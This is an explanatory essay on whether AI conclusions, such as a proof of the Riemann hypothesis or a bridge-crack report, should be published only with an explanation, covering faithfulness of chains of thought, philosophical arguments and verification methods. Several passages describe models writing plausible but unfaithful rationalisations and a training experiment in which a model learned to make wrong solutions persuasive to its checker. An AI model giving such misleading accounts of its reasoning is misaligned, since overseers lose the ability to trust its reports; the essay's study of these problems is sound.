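# Requiring AI systems to explain a conclusion before it is published: whether it can be done and what it guarantees

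## What it means to require an explanation before publication

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of computer code, which he had produced with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. No person can digest that much code, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but computers can check it. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

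The same situation can arise wherever AI systems produce conclusions that nobody can yet explain in a form people can follow. One possible response is an explanation requirement, a rule that lets people publish or act on a conclusion only if it comes with an explanation of a stated kind. Whether such a rule is workable, and what it would guarantee, depends heavily on what "explanation" means. People use the word for several different things, and it is easy to have one without the others.

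### Conclusions, publication and decisions about people

Suppose a model examines photographs of a steel bridge and reports a crack in a weld under the deck. That report is a conclusion, meaning a statement that a system presents as true. Publication is the release of a conclusion to people outside the developer who may rely on it. The developer can run the model on test photographs without publishing anything, but it publishes the crack report when it sends it to the road authority, even if no journal or newspaper mentions the bridge.

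Publishing a finding differs from using a score to decide about a person. Suppose a contractor also has the model grade the welders whose seams appear in the photographs, and dismisses those with low grades. The crack report is a claim about steel, so anyone with access to the bridge can test it without knowing how the model works. A dismissed welder first has to persuade somebody to look again, and for that he needs to know what counted against him. *What goes into an explanation?*, by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives two uses for the reasons behind such a decision: the person can challenge it, or change their behaviour to get a better result next time. Both uses depend on the decision being about a person. Legal duties to give reasons, such as those the ICO's guidance interprets, largely concern decisions of this kind, so they are an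 imperfect model for a rule about publishing findings.

### Justification, causal account and understanding

The road authority now asks the firm to explain the crack report. The firm could honestly offer any of three things.

It could offer a justification, meaning reasons to think the crack is there. Others can check these reasons no matter what process produced the report. An inspector might run an ultrasonic probe along the weld and get an echo where intact steel would give none. The firm might also point to validation, which measures how often a system is right on cases it has not seen but does not explain why. For example, the model might have been right about 970 of a thousand earlier welds that inspectors later examined.

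The firm could instead offer a causal account, which describes what in the input and the computation produced the conclusion. For example, a thin dark line with a rust stain below it may have caused the output, and the report changes to "sound" when the firm's engineers mask that part of the photograph.

The authority may really want understanding, which is a person's grasp of why the conclusion holds, good enough to apply to new cases. An engineer understands the crack if she sees that a drain empties onto the joint while braking lorries flex it, and can name the other bridges where the same thing is likely to happen. A document can help her reach that understanding but does not contain it.

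Each of these can be present without the other two. The ultrasonic echo justifies the crack report even if nobody knows what the model reacted to or why the steel gave way. A complete and accurate causal account of the model's answer can give no support to the conclusion. Suppose one camera printed the date in the corner of its photographs, most of its photographs in the training data showed damaged bridges, and the model answered "crack" because of the date stamp alone. Once the firm learned this, it would know exactly why the model gave its answer but would no longer have a reason to believe it.

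Understanding on its own is harder to picture, because nobody can understand why a crack is there unless it is there. Suppose the crack is there, and the bridge's retired designer has always known how this joint would fail and which sister bridges share the fault. She hasn't seen the photographs or the weld, and has no reason to think the failure has already happened. One could object that she understands a type of crack and not this one. Still, she could tell the authority what it would need to know about its other bridges, though not whether to close this one tonight.

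Mathematicians have encountered justification without understanding in practice. According to slides from Lean (2026), the project behind the programming language in which Alpöge wrote his proof, a team led by Johan Commelin used the language to check a proof about which the mathematician Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts". The team verified the proof and even simplified it without fully understanding it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group of mathematicians and other scholars drafted and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, says that a proof provides both certainty and understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight. Much of that disagreement is over whether justification without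 understanding counts as proof.

Guidance for organisations can blur these differences. The ICO says that an organisation giving what it calls a rationale explanation may need to show, among other things, how the system behaved in reaching the outcome, how the technical workings provide supporting evidence for the decision, and how to turn the logic into reasons that the recipient can easily understand. These three items are roughly a causal account, a justification and an aid to understanding. The firm with the date-stamp problem could supply an excellent causal account but no justification.

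### What a model writes about its own answer

If the bridge model is a language model, it can write an explanation itself. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions by writing text piece by piece. Many also accept images. The model's chain of thought is the text it writes as its reasoning before it answers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, since the written steps feed back into what the model computes next. In the best case, the chain of thought would be a log of the model's thinking in ordinary language.

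A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, either from the model or from a separate tool. Researchers are developing such tools in interpretability, the field that studies a model's internal computation by measuring it and intervening in it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present a tool that follows a chain of thought token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It uses the model's derivatives at each layer to describe in words which ideas emerge inside the model, how they pass between layers and which appear in the text. The team trained a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the written reasoning doesn't match the computation.

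A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but that reasoning does not necessarily determine the answer. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), it is frequently a rationalisation of an answer the model would have given anyway.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Suppose the bridge model writes that the weld has cracked because a dark line crosses it and rust runs from the line. An engineer would find this plausible, but if the date stamp produced the answer, the explanation is unfaithful. Conversely, a printout of every number in the computation would be faithful but would convince nobody.

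An unfaithful explanation can still contain a justification. If the dark line and the rust are in the photograph, the engineer can see them, and they are reasons to suspect a crack even if the model relied on the date stamp instead. The explanation therefore does little harm to someone who only wants to know about this weld, but it misleads anyone deciding whether to trust the model on the next bridge, where the date stamp may appear on a photograph of sound steel.

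According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), models can write plausible reasons that are not their real ones because of what training rewards. A chain of thought is rewarded when the answer is right, and a model can reach a right answer without following the steps it has written down. The paper repeats the philosopher Šekrst's argument that people treat text a model learned to produce alongside a process as a report on that process, although nothing in the training justifies this.

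It is less clear how much a faithful explanation may leave out. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) ask whether a chain reflects the model's reasoning well enough to support responsible use, so their standard depends on the use. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes a common test in which researchers add a hint to the question and count the chain as unfaithful if the hint influences the answer but the chain never mentions it. The paper argues that such a chain may be incomplete rather than false, because a model's computation is spread over many parts at once and may not reduce cleanly to a sequence of steps. That is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the road authority much. If the dark line and the date stamp both influenced the answer, a chain that names only the line contains no false statement,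 but the authority will still trust the model too much on the next bridge.

A certificate avoids these difficulties because it doesn't include an account of where the conclusion came from. Readers can check it with a simple procedure, without having to trust whoever produced it. If a model states that 8,051 is not a prime number and supplies the product 83 × 97, anyone can check the claim by multiplying. Formal proofs extend the idea to long arguments. Lean, a program that checks such proofs, has a kernel, a short piece of code that uses basic logical axioms to check a proof for gaps. De Moura (2026), chief architect at the organisation that develops Lean, describes the kernel in *Lean* as small and trusted. Programmers have written versions of it in several programming languages, and the Hindustan Times explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another.

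People must still check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, and the Lean and Mathlib communities did this separately before they certified Alpöge's proof. A certificate therefore gives very strong justification for an exactly stated claim, but it may not improve the reader's understanding. It is also of little use in the bridge example, because no set of axioms entails that a particular weld has cracked.

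### The parts of a rule

The Leiden Declaration recommends that mathematical organisations hold results from automated tools to standards that might include "requiring human descriptions of central arguments". This is only a sketch of an explanation requirement, and a working rule would have to specify several details it leaves open.

The duty to explain could fall on the model, the developer, or the person who publishes. The declaration leaves responsibility for correctness with the human authors alone, which suggests that they would also have to provide the explanation. They may be unable to do so at the time of release. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge acknowledged he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in his own proof.

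What counts as an adequate explanation also depends on who it is for. The ICO distinguishes between staff who must pass on the reasons, people affected by a decision, and auditors or outside reviewers, and notes that each group may need a different level of detail. An explanation of the crack report that satisfies a structural engineer may be useless to the official who has to decide whether to close the road.

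The rule also has to define what counts as passing, which is probably the hardest part to write. "A human description of the central argument" could mean two pages or a thousand, and it could include an account with acknowledged gaps. For example, Rubinstein's 265-page working guide to the Riemann proof, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A justification and a causal account need different tests. A test of understanding would have to examine a person, for instance by giving the engineer new bridges and seeing whether she can identify those at risk.

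Somebody must also check the explanation. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, relies on others to do this. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny. Some mathematicians now leave part of the checking to software. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. He was in effect following his own publication rule, which required a certificate instead of an explanation.

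Finally, whoever sets the requirement must decide what happens when the system fails to explain a conclusion. The strictest option is to withhold the conclusion, which is safe if it is false but dangerous if the bridge really is about to fail. A milder rule would let the firm send the crack report with a warning that nobody has explained it, so that the authority inspects the bridge before relying on the report. Or an engineer could examine the weld and publish the finding as her own, but this works only if she has her own evidence. If she signs because the model is usually right, the authority is still relying on the model's track record.

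### What the case for a rule assumes

People can want explanations for their own sake, and the Leiden Declaration counts shared understanding among the purposes of mathematics. The more common argument for requiring explanations is that they keep false conclusions from doing harm. That argument depends on four premises, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

A rule that asks for a causal account assumes that the explanation gives the real reasons for the conclusion. Researchers test this assumption by changing the question or the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too, and by comparing the text with measurements inside the model. Barez and colleagues reviewed 1,000 recent papers centred on chain of thought and found that about 21.7% rely on it to interpret the model, in systems or safety arguments that would not hold if the chains were unfaithful. A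 rule that asks only for a justification does not need the explanation to give the model's real reasons, because the ultrasonic echo is good evidence whatever happened inside the model.

Requiring an explanation also assumes that readers can use it to catch errors. The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which people judge right and wrong answers with and without an explanation. A plausible explanation could increase overreliance, which means accepting a system's conclusion when it is wrong. For example, a well-written paragraph about rust might persuade the engineer not to use her probe.

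The next premise is that no other check catches the same errors as well as an explanation does. The alternatives are certificates, direct inspection and validation. Evidence on this premise comes from trials and track records of opaque systems, whose steps from input to output people cannot follow in practice. If a probe exposes every false report of a crack at low cost, an explanation adds little protection, though it may be useful in other ways.

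Finally, someone has to be able to enforce the rule. Whether anyone can is partly a theoretical question, since formal results can show what a checker could ever establish about an explanation. It also depends on what reasons laws and courts have managed to obtain from those who owe them, and on what researchers do when they can publish without giving any. The difficulty is already visible in mathematics, where, according to Computational Complexity, mathematicians have begun to use Lean code as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they write it up in an explainable way. The Leiden Declaration objects to results that reach the public through press releases and blog posts before any review, and a journal's explanation requirement would not apply to either.

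## Arguments for and against making publication depend on an explanation

Requiring an explanation can hold back true conclusions as well as false ones, so anyone who proposes the requirement has to say what good it does. Philosophers have written a good deal about such requirements, but mostly for loans, diagnoses or scientific practice, so their arguments usually need an extra premise to count for or against a rule about publication.

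### Reasons for the people affected

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its output to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Vredenburgh (2022) uses their case to argue that some institutions owe people an explanation.

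She starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, adjust their behaviour to the rules, and get mistakes corrected. Her first premise is that this interest carries great moral weight in hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid. Her second is that opaque decisions threaten it, and that explanations protect it better than the alternatives. Her third is that everyone, including the institutions, can tolerate the burden. If all three hold, people have a right to an explanation.

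One objection to the second premise is that evidence of a mistake would serve the same purpose more easily. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family to help them. Someone who learns that her credit score cost her a job is unlikely to know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign.

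In Vredenburgh's view, a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, she needs to know what generally brings about the outcome that the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. These explanations are not causal accounts of what a model computed. For example, an Australian government program for detecting welfare fraud spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and they received mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised this general method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own case.

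Vredenburgh admits that a simple rule may misdescribe a very complex model and give people a false sense of understanding. She would provide free expert advisers, like caseworkers in a welfare office. For high-stakes decisions that distribute harms or entitlements, she would forbid procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. She would accept rougher explanations for decisions that distribute benefits.

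Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at giving people what they want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, object that requiring explanations can make decisions less accurate. An explanation helps someone argue her case only if it tracks the truth and others can check it. They argue that meeting both demands reduces accuracy wherever the decision-maker, human or machine, has to discover the right criteria along the way. They would still require explanations in some cases, but on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

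This objection seems strong for hiring, where nobody can fully write down in advance what makes a good colleague. It is much weaker for the Australian debt notices, because the rule about fortnightly income already existed and the program misapplied it.

Vredenburgh's argument does not apply to most publications, since neither a proof nor the crack report is a decision about a person. It applies if the contractor publishes its grades for individual welders and other employers use them. Even then, the argument holds only if people who receive the rule and its reasons catch mistakes they would miss if they had only the outcome and a right of appeal.

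### Understanding as the aim of inquiry

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to 1,834 configurations and had a computer check each one. The proof was controversial. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, attributed the controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. He saw the work of mathematicians as finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics.

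An argument for an explanation requirement can start from Thurston's remarks. Inquiry aims at understanding, and a result that nobody can explain doesn't provide any. If journals should publish only what serves the aim of inquiry, they should insist on an explanation. The premise about journals is the weakest of the three, and it goes beyond those remarks.

A strict explanation requirement would have kept the four-colour theorem unpublished for fifty years and denied a starting point to the people who simplified its proof. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) recounts how mathematicians simplified the proof over the years and, in 2005, formalised it in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Everyone now accepts the theorem, but there is still no proof that lets a reader see why four colours are enough, and there may never be one.

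Unexplained results can help inquiry outside mathematics too. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, considers a model that accurately identifies skin cancer. A tool that highlights the features behind the model's answers could suggest an unsuspected connection for researchers to test. The explanation doesn't have to match the model's computation closely, because the test will show whether the connection is real. This is a good reason to want explanations, but it doesn't require withholding the model's results until one is found.

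It is also unclear how many mathematicians share Thurston's view. *As Thurston Says* reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about mathematical practice are diverse and unstable, and criticises the habit of drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians. One of its main examples is Thurston's essay, which scholars have cited hundreds of times.

The argument for requiring an explanation would be much stronger if publishing unexplained results discouraged people from looking for explanations, perhaps because the credit had already gone to someone else. Publishing first would then reduce understanding in the long run. The mathematical results of 2026 offer some evidence on whether researchers behave this way.

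### Someone who can answer for the result

Scientists rely on results they can't check themselves, so they have to trust the colleagues who produced them. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that this trust is reasonable only if someone can answer for the result. If an AI system sorts a large body of data for a study, she wrote in 2024, a researcher must be able to describe, on request, the basis of the classification and the criteria behind individual cases. Nobody can do this for an opaque system, and one can't sensibly trust the system itself in this way. She concludes that there is no satisfactory account of how scientists can trust each other's AI-based results. If journals should publish only what other scientists have good grounds to trust, they should reject such results.

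Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies with a dilemma. A neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease can point to the plaques on the scan, her training on thousands of other scans, and her record of accurate diagnoses. She can't guarantee that the plaques actually led her to the diagnosis, because irrelevant features can influence people without their noticing. If her three reasons are enough to justify trusting her, reasons of the same kind can in principle justify trusting an opaque model. If they are not, nobody can reasonably trust human scientists either, which Peters considers absurd.

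Peters thinks a model needs more than a good track record. In his view, developers must also have experts verify it, design it with scientists in the relevant field, monitor and constrain it, and supply post-hoc explanations that are "sufficiently faithful" to its processing. How faithful the explanations must be depends on what is at stake in the study. He suggests that trust comes in degrees, so scientists could trust AI-based research somewhat less than research by people alone. His position amounts to a milder explanation requirement.

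Robbins doubts that anyone could tell whether a model meets the faithfulness condition. Machine learning is useful because it finds patterns that people can't put into words, so nobody can read those patterns to check an explanation against them. In response, Peters suggests using several tests together. Engineers can mask the features that an explanation highlights and see whether the model's performance drops, or compare the features that different explanation tools identify.

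These tests deal with part of the problem, because engineers can check what an explanation predicts without reading the model's internal patterns. If the bridge model still reports a crack after they cover the dark line, the line was not necessary for that conclusion. If the report changes, the line mattered, but the date stamp may have mattered too.

Koskinen's argument is weak for formal proofs. She worries that a classification can hide value-laden choices, but a proof contains none once people have checked that the code states the right theorem. For other conclusions, her argument depends on whether researchers have a method good enough to find out which criteria an opaque system used. Measurements inside models are directly relevant to that question.

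### Reliability without an explanation

A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, even if she doesn't know how vision works. Reliabilism explains this by holding that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations, calling it computational reliabilism, and Durán and Jongsma (2021) extended it to medical AI. Some opaque algorithms are reliable, so if reliabilism is correct, people can be justified in believing their results without an explanation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman 2026) quotes Durán and Jongsma as saying that their theory "makes no attempts to solve" opacity.

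Durán's indicators of reliability include formal methods, expert competence and the research culture around the system, as well as test performance. Buijsman gives the example of a system that assigns criminality scores to photographs of faces. Even if it performed well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because expert knowledge suggests that facial structure is a poor indicator of criminality.

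This makes the theory more plausible, but it also reintroduces something like a causal account. Experts can object to the face-scoring system because they know what its scores are based on. They would have no objection to the bridge model unless someone discovered that it used the date stamp, and testing it on a thousand more photographs from the same camera might not reveal that.

Buijsman doesn't dispute that reliability can justify a belief, but asks whether it justifies using a system when mistakes have serious consequences. A person usually makes the final decision after seeing the system's output, and experiments have found that people sometimes ignore systems that are right and sometimes follow systems that are wrong. Mistakes are also harder to correct if nobody knows the reasons behind them. Someone may accept all the facts an institution used and still disagree with its reasoning,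 but she can't argue against reasoning she hasn't seen.

He acknowledges that if people still get better results with an opaque system than with a less accurate one they can explain, despite these difficulties, then outcomes give no reason to reject the opaque system. Reliabilism is therefore a successful argument against requiring an explanation only if the accuracy that developers measure before publication holds on new cases and when people act on the results.

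### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work, and the bioethicist Alex London (2019) takes this as a precedent for medical AI. He argues that doctors have a duty to prevent harm to patients, and that less accurate systems cause more harm through missed diseases and unnecessary tests. He concludes that where medicine doesn't understand the underlying causes, it would be wrong to put explainability ahead of accuracy. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, make a similar argument about law and regulation. They would rather face the trade-offs of opaque systems directly than rely on explainable AI, which they call "fool's gold".

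One problem with London's argument is that doctors may not have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for a clear trade-off between the two and did not find one. If an explainable model is just as accurate for a given disease, the argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

Prescribing a drug with an unknown mechanism is also an imperfect precedent for following an opaque diagnosis. A doctor who doesn't know how a drug works can usually still say that she prescribed it because the patient has a disease and the drug helped people with that disease in a trial. A doctor who follows an opaque diagnosis can't say what about the patient led to it. Chan (2023), whose argument Buijsman discusses, thinks that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment. London could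 answer that patients care more about surviving, which is surely true of many of them.

Doctors today trust drugs whose workings are unexplained because of trials in which patients took them. The equivalent for a diagnostic system would be a trial in which doctors use it on patients, since a high score on stored images is weak evidence of how doctors will act on its answers. The strength of London's argument therefore depends on the evidence from such trials.

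### Human experts and the double standard

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asking passers-by which pair was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference.

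If people misreport their own reasons like this, it seems unfair to demand real reasons from machines. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. This argument works only if human experts don't meet the standard either and nothing else about machines justifies treating them differently. Karlan and Kugelberg similarly object that defenders of a right to explanation single out certain automated decisions without good reason.

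Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is justified in some situations, with automated transport as an example. At least two reasons support this view. A developer can copy one model into thousands of workplaces, so a hidden flaw in it could affect reports on every bridge in the country, whereas a single inspector's flaw would affect only that inspector's reports. People also have long experience of how human inspectors go wrong and can guess when one is likely to be tired or careless, but they know much less about how a model might fail. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway.

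Buijsman also defends the human practice of giving reasons. People may be bad at reporting what moved them, but others can still judge the reasons they give and decide whether to agree. The stocking experiment doesn't undermine this use of reasons. If a passer-by says that the pair on the right has a finer weave, anyone can compare the weaves and find that they are the same. Her answer is a poor account of what caused her choice, but it is also a justification that others can test and reject.

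The double-standard argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that requires a causal account than against one that requires a justification. It also needs evidence that the stocking experiment can't supply, either that a model's stated reasons are about as faithful as an expert's or that other checks catch a model's errors just as well. The participants judged stockings in a few moments, and experts giving reasons in their own field may do better.

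### Rules between publishing freely and withholding

Several compromises would let people publish or use unexplained conclusions under certain conditions. The mildest is a warning that nobody has explained the conclusion, which protects readers only if it makes them more careful. The warning could come with information about the system. Buijsman describes proposals for institutions to disclose a system's goals, how its designers translated them into specifications, how well it performs, what biases it has, and how effective human oversight is. These disclosures don't require an account of the system's inner workings. They would help people object to the system as a whole, but they wouldn't tell them what went wrong in a particular case.

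A stricter rule would require a person to adopt the conclusion and defend it. This would address much of Koskinen's concern if the person could answer questions about the conclusion and not just about the system's record. For example, the engineer could be required to defend the crack report in an oral examination by colleagues who haven't seen the model's output. Many true conclusions would fail such a test, including any proof that its human author hasn't mastered. The rule also depends on people refusing to sign conclusions they can't defend, even when refusing means losing a publication.

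Buijsman prefers to let opaque systems contribute to a decision without supplying the decision itself. He describes a system for suspected sepsis that proposes hypotheses and suggests further tests to reduce the uncertainty, but doesn't output a diagnosis. The doctor bases her diagnosis on tests that she understands, and can explain it without mentioning the system.

In another of his examples, a health insurer automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. A customer whose claim is rejected can therefore ask a person why. The company does not have to explain the automatic payments, because nobody needs to contest them, but it regularly checks them for accuracy.

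For Robbins, whether an output needs an explanation depends on whether people can verify it independently. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can settle the matter, so he sees no ethical value in also explaining the classification. But nobody can verify a model's choice of the best candidate for a job, because even if that person turns out to be excellent, someone else might have been better. The question is then whether the model's criteria were acceptable. Robbins thinks post-hoc explanations can't settle this, because they are like the guesses of an outside committee that never spoke to the hiring committee. He recommends avoiding opaque models wherever interpretability is required.

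Applied to publication, his distinction would favour releasing the crack report and the formal proof, which others can check, and withholding an opaque ranking of welders. This is probably the most workable of the compromises, but errors can go unnoticed when the system reports that nothing is wrong. A doctor will order a biopsy when the model reports cancer, but she may not when it reports that a mole is harmless. Similarly, the road authority will send an inspector to a weld that the model classifies as cracked, but not to the hundreds it classifies as sound. The sepsis system can also fail this way if it leaves out a hypothesis that the doctor never thinks of. Independent checks can replace explanations only if someone also applies them to a fair sample of the cases in which the system reports no problem.

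## What theory shows an explanation rule can and cannot guarantee

Simple arithmetic shows how many of the conclusions that pass an explanation requirement are still wrong. Results from logic, computer science and machine learning show limits on how well such a requirement can work.

### The rule as a filter

Suppose a system produces 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 are correct. A reviewer reads the explanation for each one and passes 80% of the correct conclusions and 40% of the wrong ones, so 720 correct conclusions and 40 wrong ones are published. Of these 760, 5.3% are wrong, compared with 10% if everything had been published. But the reviewer also withholds 180 correct conclusions to stop 60 wrong ones.

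More generally, let c be the share of conclusions that are correct, r the share of correct conclusions that pass, and w the share of wrong conclusions that pass. The error rate among published conclusions is

(1 − c)w / (cr + (1 − c)w).

For a given c, this rate depends only on the ratio of w to r. Before review, there is one wrong conclusion for every nine correct ones. The reviewer passes wrong conclusions half as often as correct ones, so after review there is one for every eighteen. Stricter review lowers the error rate only if it lowers w relative to r. A reviewer who passes 8% of correct conclusions and 4% of wrong ones also leaves an error rate of 5.3%, but withholds 828 correct conclusions.

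Now suppose explanations become so persuasive that 95% of both correct and wrong conclusions pass. Then 855 correct conclusions and 95 wrong ones are published, so 10% of published conclusions are wrong, the same share as without the rule. The rule still withholds 45 correct conclusions, and readers may believe that somebody has screened the rest.

The value of the rule also depends on how often the system is correct. In the original example, the reviewer withholds three correct conclusions for each wrong one. If 99% of the system's conclusions were correct, the same reviewer would withhold 198 correct ones to stop six wrong ones, or 33 for each. If only half were correct, the reviewer would withhold 100 correct ones to stop 300 wrong ones. An explanation requirement therefore becomes harder to justify as systems become more reliable.

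Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With the original numbers, it does more good than harm only if publishing a wrong conclusion is more than three times as bad as withholding a correct one. That is plausible for a claim that a drug is safe, but not for the crack report, because a false report would lead the road authority to make an unnecessary inspection, while withholding a true one could lead to the loss of the bridge.

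### What happens when passing earns a reward

Developers want their systems' conclusions to be published, so they have a reason to train the systems to write explanations that pass. This training pushes the pass rates for correct and wrong conclusions closer together. Correct conclusions already pass 80% of the time, so their rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points, while the rate for wrong conclusions can rise by 60. When a system has reached a wrong conclusion, it can earn the reward either by correcting it or by explaining it more persuasively. The reward is the same either way, and persuasion may well be easier if the problem is hard.

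The error rate also rises without any training if the firm can try again after a rejection. Suppose the firm can submit up to three explanations for each conclusion, and the reviewer judges each one independently at the original rates. A correct conclusion then gets through 99.2% of the time and a wrong one 78.4%, which raises the error rate from 5.3% to about 8.1%. A rule is therefore much weaker than it looks if it doesn't limit, or at least record, the number of attempts.

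In an experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*) trained a language model to write solutions to grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for convincing a second model that the solutions were correct. They continued each round of training until fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. The reward made wrong answers more persuasive, as in the arithmetic above, and also made the system wrong more often.

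After each round, however, the team retrained the checking model on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, and the solver then generally needed more training to exploit it. Some checkers withstood all 8,000 steps of an attack. The team could therefore sometimes resist the pressure towards persuasion, but only because they knew the right answers and could correct the checker's mistakes.

### Being convinced without being told why

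An ideal filter would pass every correct conclusion and no wrong ones. For certain kinds of claims, computer scientists have designed procedures that come as close to this as anyone likes without requiring an explanation.

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a checker of a claim by answering questions. The prover can have unlimited computing power, but the checker has limited time and doesn't trust the prover. The procedure must be complete, which means an honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim. It must also be sound, which means no prover can convince the checker of a false claim, except with some small probability. In the filter model, completeness makes r close to 100% and soundness makes w close to zero. Soundness applies to every possible prover, including one trained to be persuasive,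 and no human reviewer of explanations can offer that guarantee.

For example, suppose the firm claims its model can tell apart two steel plates that look identical to an inspector.

1. The inspector shows the model one of the plates.
2. He takes both plates behind a screen and tosses a coin. On heads he brings out the same plate again, and on tails he brings out the other one.
3. The model answers whether he switched.
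4. They repeat this 20 times, and the inspector accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

A model that can tell the plates apart passes every time, while one that can't has to guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The inspector therefore has very good reason to believe the claim, but he still doesn't know whether the plates differ in alloy, thickness or surface grain.

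The checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. He knew before each answer whether he had switched the plates, so he could have written down all the correct answers himself. Formally, the procedure is a zero-knowledge proof because he could produce a convincing imitation of the whole exchange without the prover's help.

Because the test can be imitated, publishing a video of it gives viewers no reason to be convinced. The inspector and the firm could have agreed on the sequence of switches beforehand. Cryptographers have developed versions in which the prover sends a single message that anyone can check later, but these need extra assumptions, such as a random string that everybody trusts. The claim being proved also has to be exactly the one that matters. The firm could pass the plate test by spotting a scratch too fine for the inspector to see, which would tell him nothing about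 the steel.

These procedures cover a wide range of claims. Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Karloff, Fortnow and Nisan, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any claim with a certificate that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof.

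A formal proof is a certificate of this kind, so a mathematician could in principle convince everyone that Lean accepts his proof without showing them any of it. That would satisfy a journal that required only justification, but not one that required understanding.

Like formal proofs, interactive proofs are of little use for the weld. They work only for claims that someone can state exactly and test with questions that a false claim would fail.

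### True conclusions that have no short proof

Reviewers have limited time, so a workable rule would probably limit the length of explanations. In mathematics, any such limit permanently excludes some true conclusions.

Part of this follows from counting. A finite alphabet allows only finitely many texts within any length limit, and each can prove at most one theorem. A system with infinitely many theorems must therefore have infinitely many whose shortest proof exceeds the limit, a fact that *Long and short proofs* credits to Norwood. This isn't very troubling by itself, because all but finitely many of those theorems are too long to state within the limit.

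The more serious problem is that some theorems are short to state but extremely long to prove. Consider the sentence "This statement cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic in fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Suppose the sentence had a proof shorter than that. Then it would be false, and checking the short proof step by step within Peano arithmetic would prove its negation. The axioms would prove both the sentence and its negation. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence has no proof that short and is therefore true.

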